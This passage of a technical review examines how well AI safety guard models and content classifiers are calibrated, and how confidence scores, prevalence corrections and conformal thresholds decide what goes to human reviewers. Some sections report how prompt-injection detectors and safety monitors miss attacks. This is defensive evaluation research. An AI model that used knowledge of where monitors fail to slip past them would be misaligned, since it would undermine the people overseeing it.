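Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts, where it helped every guard except WildGuard. Excluding WildGuard, it lowered the average from 22.4% to 20.9%. The improvement was larger on the jailbreak prompts, where the average for all six guards fell from 50.8% to 43.9%. Temperature scaling worked better for responses. Batch calibration fails when a batch is mostly harmful, because it treats the guard's correct tendency to flag as a bias.

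### Training on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos addressed a different problem: guards can give very different scores to responses that mean much the same thing. One guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. To fix this, they generated paraphrases of chatbot responses, chose a target score for each group of paraphrases, and trained six guards to score every paraphrase close to its group's target. The training used no human labels. Calibration improved for four of the six guards, although the training was not designed to improve it.

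| Guard | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 28.3% | 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 25.6% | 18.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.3% | 42.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.3% | 44.4% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.7% | 8.9% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7% | 12.7% |

IBM's two Granite guards were well calibrated before the training and less so afterwards. Their best temperatures after training were 0.75 and 0.57, which means their scores had become underconfident. The training may simply pull scores towards the middle, which would correct an overconfident guard but make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

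Unlike temperature scaling, this training can change the order of items and the verdicts. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy rose from about 72% to 75%. Temperature scaling alone lowered that guard's ECE to 17.4%, and combining the two methods lowered it to 11.8%. These results don't show whether its true detections now outscore its false ones more often.

### Newer guards and overconfident errors

Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed*, from September 2026, introduced LLaDA-Guard and compared it with twelve older guards. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can predict them with the label "safe" and with the label "unsafe". It then chooses the label that gave better predictions.

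| Guard | Year | Average ECE | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2024 | 9.5% | 78.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 2024 | 10.9% | 84.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 2025 | 12.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 2025 | 13.8% | 82.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 2026 | 8.8% | 84.9% |

ECE figures from different papers are not comparable. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an ECE of 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's dataset, while *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5%. The F1 scores also differ, at 66% and 79% respectively, so the two teams probably ran the guard with different settings.

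Good calibration on chat doesn't carry over to other formats either. In tests by Pham and colleagues, the same small Qwen3Guard had an ECE below 10% on every chat benchmark but 49% on records of AI agents using tools. Every public guard they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one benchmark of agent behaviour or custom policies.

LLaDA-Guard also made fewer overconfident errors (wrong verdicts with more than 90% confidence) than Qwen3Guard, which was the best at ranking harmful items above harmless ones. Reviewers are least likely to question these errors, but an operator can lower the rate of overconfident errors without correcting any verdict. In the four-item example, the guard flags B at both 0.989 and 0.818, but B counts as an overconfident error only at 0.989. The rate also combines misses with false detections.

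*Safety Reconstructed* reports a few figures for false detections alone, from 339 harmless prompts containing suspicious trigger words. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 20 of them with an average confidence of 68%, so a higher threshold would probably remove many of these flags. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged only three, but with an average confidence of 90%. Three false flags are too few to describe its usual behaviour. The set also has no harmful prompts, so nobody can tell whether true detections would have scored higher.

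### What a single ECE hides

Expected calibration error (ECE) combines errors on flagged items with errors on passed ones. Liu and colleagues' error rates and dataset sizes give approximate counts for Llama Guard 3 on two sets of prompts.

| | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| True detections | 491 | 181 |
| False detections | 43 | 125 |
| Misses | 263 | 181 |
| Precision | 92% | 59% |
| ECE | 20.5% | 14.5% |

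The guard has a lower ECE on ToxicChat than on WildGuardMix, even though four in ten of its flags on ToxicChat are wrong. On WildGuardMix, most of its errors are misses, so the high ECE mainly reflects unjustified confidence that prompts are safe. Comparing the two ECEs would therefore mislead an operator worried about false detections. Hu calculates the ECE separately for harmful and harmless items, which avoids some of this confusion.

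The ECE also depends on the number of bands. Suppose a guard flags 100 items, scoring 50 at 0.91 and 50 at 0.99. All the items in the first group are true detections, but five in the second are false. With ten equal bands, all 100 items fall into the top band, where the mean score is 0.95 and 95% of the flags are correct, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bands, the two groups separate, each with a gap of 0.09, and the ECE is 9%. The scores also rank true and false detections worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.24, because every false detection is in the higher-scoring group.

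This matters for guards because so many of their scores lie above 0.90. General language models have the same problem when they state their confidence in round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice test changed by up to about 13% of its value between ten and twenty bands. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the ranking of models can also depend on the version of ECE. Adding bands can make ECE less accurate, because each band then holds fewer items and chance creates larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this distortion is worst for well-calibrated models and small samples.

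The Brier score, which doesn't use bands, is the average squared difference between the guard's score and the outcome, which is 1 for a true detection and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. In the example with 100 flags, the Brier score is 0.053. If the guard had given every item a score of 0.95, it would have been 0.048. By this measure, the guard's scores are worse than a constant, although the ECE with ten bands is zero in both cases.

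## Safety-Flag: whether confidence shows which decisions need human review

An operator with a few human reviewers can let a classifier decide the items it is confident about and send the rest to the reviewers. This helps only if wrong decisions tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Safety-Flag, a benchmark that Hu released in July 2026, tests whether this holds for general language models and guard models, and also measures their false detections and calibration.

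### Seven datasets, one question

Hu drew 198 to 200 items from each of seven public datasets, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The datasets include offensive dialogue, jailbreak prompts and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Hu had six open general-purpose models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, classify the same items. Each model answered (A) to flag the item or (B) not to, and gave a confidence score from 1 to 10. Hu also recorded the token probability of the chosen letter, normalised over A and B.

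The ECE figures below use this token probability.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful | ECE, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 8.0% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 7.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% | 31.0% | 6.3% |
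| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 3.0% | 73.0% |

All six were overconfident. Their average confidence was 94%, but Hu found that they were right only 74% of the time.

Half the items were harmful and Llama flagged nearly every item, so only about 52% of its flags were correct. This was partly due to the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters so that B meant "flag", Llama's false-positive rate on the dangerous-sounding requests fell from 97% to 33%. On a dataset of moral judgements, the same swap raised OLMo's false-positive rate from 3% to 73%. These rates therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, and an operator who rewrites the prompt needs to measure them again.

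Four guard models, each using its own format, judged six of the datasets. They flagged between 3.8% and 18.7% of harmless items, compared with an average of 32.9% for the general models. But ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four kinds of harm, missed half of the harmful items, and Llama Guard 3 missed a third. WildGuard had the best balance. It flagged 13.1% of harmless items and missed 10.9% of harmful ones, although its training data overlapped with one of the datasets.

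### Calibration on harmful and harmless items

Llama's ECE was 3.0% on harmful items and 73.0% on harmless ones. It classified only 15% of the harmless items correctly, so its average confidence on them must have been about 88%. The low ECE on harmful items doesn't show that Llama can tell harmful items from harmless ones, because a model that flagged every item with 95% confidence would have an ECE of 5% on harmful items and 95% on harmless ones.

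OLMo had nearly the lowest ECE over all items, yet missed more than half of the harmful ones. Its overall ECE of 12.7% is below the average of its ECEs for harmful and harmless items, because overconfidence on harmful items partly cancelled underconfidence on harmless ones in the same score band. An operator who chose a model by overall ECE would rank OLMo almost equal to Qwen2.5-32B, which missed 8.7% of harmful items.

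The overall ECE also depends on the mix of items. It can't exceed the average of the two classes' ECEs, weighted by each class's share of the items. If 90% of the benchmark had been harmful, Llama's overall ECE would have been at most 0.9 × 3.0% + 0.1 × 73.0% = 10.0%, with no change in how it scored either kind of item.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports results for detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read. One detector, Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, scored 60 documents with hidden scams or misinformation and 778 harmless ones. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.2% over all the documents but 90.7% on the attacks alone, which it gave an average score of only about 0.09. The attacks made up 7.2% of the documents, so they could add at most 7.2 percentage points to the overall ECE.

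Biswas also varied the share of harmless inputs in a synthetic example. The overall ECE changed, but the attack-only figures stayed constant because they are averages over attacks alone. A detector with a bad attack-only figure can still catch most attacks. Prompt-Guard-2 caught 78% of the attacks because Biswas had set its threshold at 0.004.

Computing ECE separately for harmful and harmless items helps locate errors, but even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have high per-class ECE. Suppose a classifier flags 100 items as harmful with 0.80 confidence, and 80 of them are harmful. Its overall ECE is zero. However, its accuracy is 100% on the harmful items, a gap of 20 points from its confidence, and 0% on the harmless ones, a gap of 80 points.

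The ECE for harmless items can also be low when most flags are wrong, because correct passes far outnumber false detections. Suppose the classifier in the earlier million-item example gave every verdict a confidence of 100%. Its ECE on harmless items would be only 1%, although about 92% of its flags are wrong. A tester has to measure calibration among the flagged items to find out whether a high score on a flag can be trusted. Hu's published averages don't include this measurement, but anyone could calculate it from the released verdicts and scores.

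### The risk–coverage curve

To test whether confidence can identify the decisions that need human review, evaluators sort all decisions from most to least confident. The classifier keeps the most confident decisions, and people review the rest. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the share of decisions the classifier keeps and selective risk as the error rate among them. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

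Here is a made-up case with five decisions.

| Confidence | Decision | Coverage down to here | Error rate down to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 20% | 0 |
| 0.95 | Right | 40% | 0 |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 60% | 1/3 |
| 0.80 | Right | 80% | 1/4 |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, 0.20, and lower is better. Putting both errors at the bottom would give 0.13, while a random order would average 0.40.

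Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to errors at the top of the list. In a list of five, an error in first place adds 0.46 to the area and one in last place adds 0.04, a ratio of more than eleven to one. They propose dividing the number of errors kept by the total number of items instead of the number of items kept, which reduces the ratio to five to one. This changed the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets.

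Hu reports these error rates for the decisions a model keeps:

| Model | All decisions | Most confident 80% | Most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Reviewing the less confident half of decisions would catch about 76% of Gemma's errors and 62% of OLMo's, whereas reviewing a random half would catch 50%. OLMo would still be wrong on about a quarter of the unreviewed decisions, partly because its confidence isn't comparable across datasets. When Hu ranked decisions within each dataset separately, OLMo's error rate on the more confident half fell to 19.3%.

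These error rates combine misses with false detections. Llama made only about 50 misses in the whole benchmark, but the half of its decisions with the highest confidence contained about 230 errors. At least about 180 of those errors were therefore false detections, and a reviewer who checked only the least confident decisions would not see them.

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple rule for how much review improves accuracy: the gain equals the share of items reviewed times the share of those items that the model got wrong. For Gemma, reviewers would take half the items and find errors in 26% of them, which would raise accuracy by 13 percentage points if the reviewers were always right.

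Kivlichan and colleagues also found that sending moderators the comments with scores nearest 0.5 consistently worked better than sending them those with the highest toxicity scores. High-scoring comments are often toxic, so reviewing them mostly confirms the classifier's decisions.

Low confidence doesn't reliably identify items on which people disagree. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 news comments, each labelled with the share of raters who called it toxic. The model's confidence was no better than chance at finding the comments that most divided the raters (AUROC 0.46). It still helped reduce the weighted total of errors when a miss counted five times as much as a wrongful removal. Yadav attributes that benefit to the coincidence that comments the model scored at 0.5 had a calibrated toxicity of 0.24, close to the 0.17 at which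 removal became the better choice under that weighting.

### Token probability or stated confidence

Hu's two kinds of confidence have opposite strengths.

| Model | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AURC, token | AURC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.6% | 8.8% | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8% | 10.5% | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 8.6% | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.7% | 16.6% | 0.137 | 0.152 |
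| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7% | 4.0% | 0.246 | 0.305 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 18.9% | 0.300 | 0.329 |

For every model, stated confidence was better calibrated, but token probability ranked errors better. The ten-step scale for stated confidence produces many ties, which probably explains part of the difference in ranking. Hu also asked each model the same question five times and measured confidence by the agreement between its answers. This measure ranked errors worse than token probability for all six models.

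Token probability is the better option for choosing what to review, where it is available. Its poor calibration is also easier to correct. After temperature scaling, its ECE was lower than that of unscaled stated confidence for every model except OLMo. Some providers hide token probabilities, however, so stated confidence is the only one of the two that their operators can use.

The comparison may not hold for other ways of measuring token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before them. Across five models and four question-answering datasets, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70 for separating right answers from wrong ones. The figure for token probability was 0.57 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Hu used the second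 method, which favours token probability.

### Learning when to escalate

An operator can also combine several signals. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict is right. Its inputs include token probabilities, stated confidence and whether the language model answered "inconclusive". The language model can give that answer either because evidence is missing, in which case the item can go to a senior reviewer, or because the policy doesn't cover the case, which suggests that the policy needs rewriting.

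In one test, GPT-4o mini gave about 900 verdicts on OpenAI's moderation dataset, and 150 were wrong. The best simple rule, based on the gap between the two most probable answers, sent 331 verdicts to reviewers, while the trained model sent 148. The published F1 scores imply that the simple rule caught 117 errors and the trained model 105, so the trained model found almost as many errors while sending reviewers less than half as many verdicts.

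The reported savings are too large. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error, and report that the trained model cut total costs from $127 without any review to $38. But their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. It leaves the error out of the undetected ones and then also subtracts its cost from the cost of the review. Adding up the costs directly, with one undetected error as the unit, gives:

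| Method | Errors left | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Best simple rule | 33 | 331 | 33 + 0.64 × 331 = 245 |
| Trained model | 45 | 148 | 45 + 0.64 × 148 = 140 |

The trained model saves about 7%, but the simple rule costs much more than no review. A different threshold might save more, since Bachar and colleagues chose theirs using the same formula. At these costs, a review is worthwhile only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. Applying that 64% cutoff requires calibrated probabilities, but a team with a fixed number of reviewers only needs a good ranking of which verdicts are most likely to be wrong.

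On short videos, the trained model predicted errors better than the simple rules for GPT-4o mini but worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each of these tests included only 45 errors. The method also needs labelled examples for training.

### What a score of 90% means when harm is rare

Half of Safety-Flag's items are harmful, so a score calibrated on them has to be corrected for the lower prevalence of live traffic. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, describe the correction for medical tests. It is easiest to do with odds, the probability that an item is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless:

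live odds = odds from the score × (odds of harm in live traffic / odds of harm in the test)

A score of 0.90 calibrated on a balanced test gives odds of harm of 0.90/0.10 = 9. Before scoring, the odds of harm are 1 in that test and 1/999 in live traffic with one harmful item in a thousand. The same score in live traffic therefore gives odds of 9 × 1/999, or about 0.009, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

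The same calculation gives the chance of harm for other scores and prevalences:

| Score calibrated on a balanced test | 10% harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

If 0.1% of items are harmful, an item would need a score of about 0.9999 to have a 90% chance of being harmful. A benchmark with about 700 harmless items is too small to establish that such a score is calibrated, because harmless items would have to receive that score about 9,000 times less often than harmful ones.

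The correction assumes that harmful and harmless items each score the same in live traffic as in the test. Safety-Flag includes harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous. Ordinary harmless messages probably score lower, in which case high scores on live traffic would be more reliable than the table suggests. Harmful messages may also score differently, for instance if users disguise them.

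The score must also be calibrated before the correction. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) points out that the scores of modern neural networks usually aren't calibrated. If only 75% of the test items scored at 0.90 are harmful, the odds are 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and the live probability is 0.3%. Like temperature scaling, the correction doesn't change the order of the items.

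The best choice of model also depends on prevalence. If a miss and a false detection are equally bad, OLMo is the best of Hu's six general models when harm is rare, because it flags the fewest harmless items. But at one harmful item in a thousand, flagging nothing would have an error rate of 0.1%, compared with OLMo's 9.8%. At that prevalence, OLMo would be worth using on its own only if one miss were at least as bad as about 213 false detections.

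### Larger models and real posts

Safety-Flag covers only English, single-turn items with yes-or-no labels, and it doesn't break errors down by social group or dialect. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items to check the labels. Agreement was high overall (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87) but lower on the 25 items from Aegis, a dataset of user prompts and interactions (0.68 and 0.61).

The six general models are also small by current standards. Hu tested GPT-5.4 mini for comparison, and it flagged 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones. Its token probabilities were hidden, so how well they rank its errors is unknown. Yadav measured the stated confidence of 14 newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 variants, and found ECEs between 5% and 19%. That test used only 56 comments, too few to rank the models reliably. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and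 colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison of 15 leading models, found that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated.

In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested selective review on 3,689 posts from the social network Bluesky, about 30% of them unsafe. They used two models, Jev and Laya, that return a choice and a confidence instead of text. They gave each model five similar posts with the past decisions on them.

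| Model | Accuracy, all posts | Posts with confidence of at least 0.8 | Accuracy on those posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| Laya | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |

Reviewing the other 28% of posts would catch about 69% of Jev's errors. With Laya, the same rule would send four-fifths of the posts to reviewers. Laya's decisions on the rest would be no more reliable than before, because it was slightly less accurate on the posts it was most confident about than on all posts.

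## Setting thresholds from harmless traffic

An operator needs to know how common harm is to calculate the chance that a flag is right, and for live traffic that figure is usually a guess. The false-positive rate avoids this problem because it depends only on harmless items, which operators have in large numbers. In July 2026, Cisco released free software that converts a detector's scores so that each threshold corresponds to a fixed false-positive rate.

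### Why count harmless items

Berlin (2026) argues for setting thresholds from harmless traffic in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*. Attackers change tactics when a detector starts blocking them, so the harmful items in a training set reflect past attacks. Harmful items are also rare, usually below 0.1% of traffic according to Cisco. Harmless traffic is plentiful and changes more slowly, so a rate measured on it stays accurate for longer.

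Frequent retraining is also a problem because each new version of a detector tends to give different scores. A threshold that blocked 1 in 1,000 harmless requests may block 1 in 200 after an update. OpenAI warns that policies built on its moderation scores may need recalibration for this reason.

### From raw score to rarity

Suppose a team runs its detector on 10,000 harmless requests and sorts the scores. If the 100th highest is 0.62, a threshold of 0.62 flags about 1% of harmless requests. The software gives every score in the list a false-positive rate in this way and joins the points into a curve on which a higher score never has a higher rate. It then puts the rate on a logarithmic scale. For a false-positive rate F between 10% and 0.01%, the new score, which we can call the rarity score, is

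rarity score = 0.2 × log₁₀(1/F) − 0.1

Each tenfold drop in the rate adds 0.2. Below 0.01% the steps get smaller, so that 0.001% becomes 0.85 and 0.0001% becomes 0.95.

When the team retrains the detector, it scores harmless requests again and fits a new curve. Here are made-up raw scores for two versions.

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests at or above, of 10,000 | Raw score, old version | Raw score, new version | Rarity score |
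|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

After the update, a customer who blocks at a raw score of 0.91 would block more harmless requests, while one who blocks at a rarity score of 0.50 would still block about 1 in 1,000 of them. The second customer could also send requests to reviewers at a rarity score of 0.30 and log them at 0.10.

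The rarity score doesn't measure the chance that a flag is right. If a detector gave every request a random number, a threshold of 0.50 would, after fitting, flag 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, as intended, but also only 1 in 1,000 harmful ones. Berlin acknowledges that a detector with hardly any recall would still fit the scale, and would judge new versions separately by comparing their recall at the same false-positive rate. Like temperature scaling, the conversion keeps the order of the scores, apart from ties.

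An operator can still estimate precision by counting flags and subtracting the expected number of false detections. If a million requests arrive in a day and nearly all are harmless, a threshold of 0.50 should produce about 1,000 false detections. If the detector flags 1,500 requests, about 500 of those flags are correct, so precision is about one third. But if the operator knows the false-positive rate only to within 50%, the number of false detections could be anywhere from 500 to 1,500, and precision could be between zero and two thirds.

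The rate also applies to one detector at a time. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set each of seven monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Any two of them together flagged between 1.5% and 1.9%.

### The 16/p rule

If the true false-positive rate is p, a detector will flag np of n harmless items on average. When p is small, the standard deviation of that count is close to √(np), and about 95% of samples fall within two standard deviations of the average. To estimate p to within 50%, two standard deviations must equal half the average:

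2√(np) = np/2, so np = 16 and n = 16/p

The team therefore needs enough harmless items to expect about 16 false detections. For a margin of r instead of one half, the same steps give n = 4/(r²p).

| Target rate | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

Even with 16,000 harmless items, a false detection rate measured at a target of 0.1% could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.15%. The rule of three needs fewer items, about 3/p with no false detections among them, but it shows only that the rate is below a chosen limit p.

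Refining the curve helps little. The share of new harmless items that score above the kth highest of n averages k/(n + 1), slightly less than k/n. Berlin's software makes a similar correction. With 50,000 harmless items and a target of 0.1%, the correction changes the rate by about 0.6% of its value, while chance can change it by 28% in either direction.

The software gives rarity scores even where it has no data. With 10,000 harmless items, it extrapolates a rarity score of 0.85 (1 in 100,000) from the two highest-scoring items. Berlin advises collecting more harmless items instead of relying on this extrapolation.

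The items also have to be harmless. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an unreviewed sample of 16,000 requests contains about 16 harmful ones. If those have the 16 highest scores, the threshold for a false-detection rate of 0.1% will be above the score of every harmless request in the sample, and the detector will miss attacks it could have caught within that limit.

### The published test used card fraud

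Cisco (2026) sells AI Defense, which screens prompts and responses for attacks, data leaks and harmful content. Berlin's paper tests the method on card fraud and gives no results for such detectors. The data are a public set of 284,807 transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, and the detector is a simple statistical model. Berlin fitted the curve on 59,706 legitimate transactions and measured the false-positive rate on another 139,315. The last column below, calculated from those two sample sizes, shows how far the measured rate would typically miss the target by chance (one standard deviation).

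| Target rate | Measured rate | Miss, relative to target | Typical miss by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.053% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 1.023% | 2.3% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1005% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.0093% | 7% | 49% |

All four misses are less than half the typical size, so another random split of the same data would probably produce larger ones. At the 0.01% target, the measured rate is based on only 13 flagged transactions, and its exact interval is 0.005% to 0.016%.

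The test shows that the curve works when the new harmless items resemble the old ones. Both sets came from the same data, so the test doesn't show whether the curve still works when harmless traffic changes. Berlin also fitted the curve for only one version of one detector, although the method is meant to keep thresholds stable between versions.

At the 0.1% threshold, the detector caught 83% of the fraud. That works out to about 200 true detections and 140 false ones, a precision of 59%. If fraud were rarer, the precision would fall but the rarity score would stay at 0.50.

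Berlin chose this detector because its highest scores stayed distinct. The highest scores of a more complex model, a boosted-tree classifier, bunched together, so Berlin could not set its false-positive rate below about 0.1%. Guard models can have the same problem. Na found that one reasoning guard's scores were nearly all zero or one. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before giving a verdict, Karne had to set the 1% threshold within a hundred-millionth of 1. Some verdicts then depended on numerical noise, and 17% to 25% of requests got a different verdict when Karne ran the model again.

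### Conformal thresholds

Berlin's curve estimates the false-positive rate. Conformal prediction, an older statistical method, can guarantee an upper limit on it under certain conditions. ConformalGuard, the system that Bista and colleagues published in October 2026, applies it to email. It compares each new email with n emails that people have confirmed as legitimate:

p = (1 + number of legitimate emails that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

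The system flags an email only if its p is α or less, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below α. This p is the email's rank among legitimate emails, not the probability that the email is phishing.

With n = 99, if three of the legitimate emails score at least as high as the new one, p is 4/100. If none do, p is 1/100. If the new email is also legitimate and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. Flagging only emails that outscore all 99 therefore flags at most 1% of legitimate emails. Ties can only lower this rate, because an email that ties for first is not flagged.

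With 99 legitimate emails, p can't be lower than 1/100. The system therefore couldn't flag anything under a limit of 0.5%, because 99 emails provide no evidence about rarer scores. That limit needs at least 199 legitimate emails, and a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999. ConformalGuard sends emails to an analyst when p is 0.10 or less, sends them to a specialist at 0.01 or less, and blocks them automatically at 0.005 or less.

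The 16/p rule requires 1,600 harmless items at a rate of 1%, while the conformal method seems to need only 99. But the conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of 99 emails that a team might have collected. A team has only one set, and the threshold it produces may have a true rate above the limit. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how the true rate varies from set to set. For n emails and a limit of α, it follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 emails and a limit of 1%, the true rate exceeds 2% for 14% of sets and 3% for 5% of them. With 1,599 emails, it lies between about 0.6% and 1.5% for 95% of sets, much as the 16/p rule predicts.

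Bates and colleagues also show how to make the guarantee hold for a chosen share of sets, which requires a stricter threshold. With 1,000 harmless items and a guarantee that holds for 90% of sets, a p of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

All these results require exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new harmless items is equally likely. Random draws from the same traffic meet this condition, but emails from last year or from a different company may not. The way a team collects its sample can also break the condition. If the "confirmed legitimate" emails are mostly ones that an earlier filter let through, they will tend to have low scores, which makes the threshold too low. The team also has to finalize the classifier before scoring the sample, and score legitimate emails again after any change to the model or its prompt.

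Bista and colleagues show that if the two groups of legitimate emails differ, the limit rises from α to at most α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance, which measures the difference on a scale from 0 to 1. An ε of only 0.05 raises a guaranteed limit of 1% to 6%.

### Results on phishing email

Bista and colleagues compared this method with the usual one, which picks a threshold from labelled validation emails. They set the conformal threshold from 2,000 legitimate emails, aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%, and tested on 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails.

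| Classifier | Method | Legitimate emails flagged | Unwanted emails caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | Usual | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT, trained on the task | Conformal | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | Usual | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |

For Claude, the usual threshold flagged four times as many legitimate emails as it should have. If it really flagged no more than 1% of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, chance can't explain the excess, but tied scores probably can. Claude gave only eleven different scores, so the cut-off for the top 1% may have fallen on a value that many legitimate emails shared, and all of them would then have been flagged. The conformal formula counts ties against flagging, so it set the threshold at the next value up. A tester who counted ties the same way would probably have found that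 threshold without the conformal method. Bista and colleagues accept that the method doesn't improve the ranking of emails, and that an ordinary threshold chosen with hindsight could match it.

Finer scores helped GPT-4o more, which had caught only 56% of unwanted emails at its conformal threshold. When Bista and colleagues averaged its scores over three runs, with some randomness in the answers, the number of different scores rose to 105. At the conformal threshold, GPT-4o then caught 73% of unwanted emails and flagged 0.5% of legitimate ones.

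They also tried smaller samples with BERT. With 100 legitimate emails, the false-positive rate averaged 0.6%, but its standard deviation between samples was 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points, and they recommend using at least 1,000.

One test of exchangeability set the threshold on legitimate emails from one public collection and measured false positives on another, then swapped the two collections. BERT's false-positive rate rose to 2.1% in one direction (about 17 of 801 emails), and GPT-4o's rose to 1.7% in the other. Claude's stayed below 1% in both.

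### From curated prompts to real ones

Chatbot traffic can differ much more from a test collection. In *Beyond AUROC* (November 2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested detectors of attacks on chatbots. One of them, MTK, compares a chatbot's internal activity on each prompt with its activity on 1,600 reference prompts. They used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set MTK's threshold so that it would flag 5% of harmless prompts. It flagged close to 5% of other Dolly prompts. They then ran it on 500 harmless prompts written by real users, from ToxicChat, and repeated the test with a threshold set using about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts.

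| Chatbot | Flagged, threshold from Dolly | Flagged, threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% |

Some of the excess could be due to chance, because a 5% threshold set on 200 prompts depends on only the ten or so that score highest. The formula from Bates and colleagues implies that, for one set of 200 in twenty, the true rate on more Dolly prompts would exceed about 8%. The 500 test prompts add some chance error, and Tehabsim and colleagues put the combined limit at about 9%. All four results for MTK exceed that limit, as do 16 of the 20 results across all five detectors in the study.

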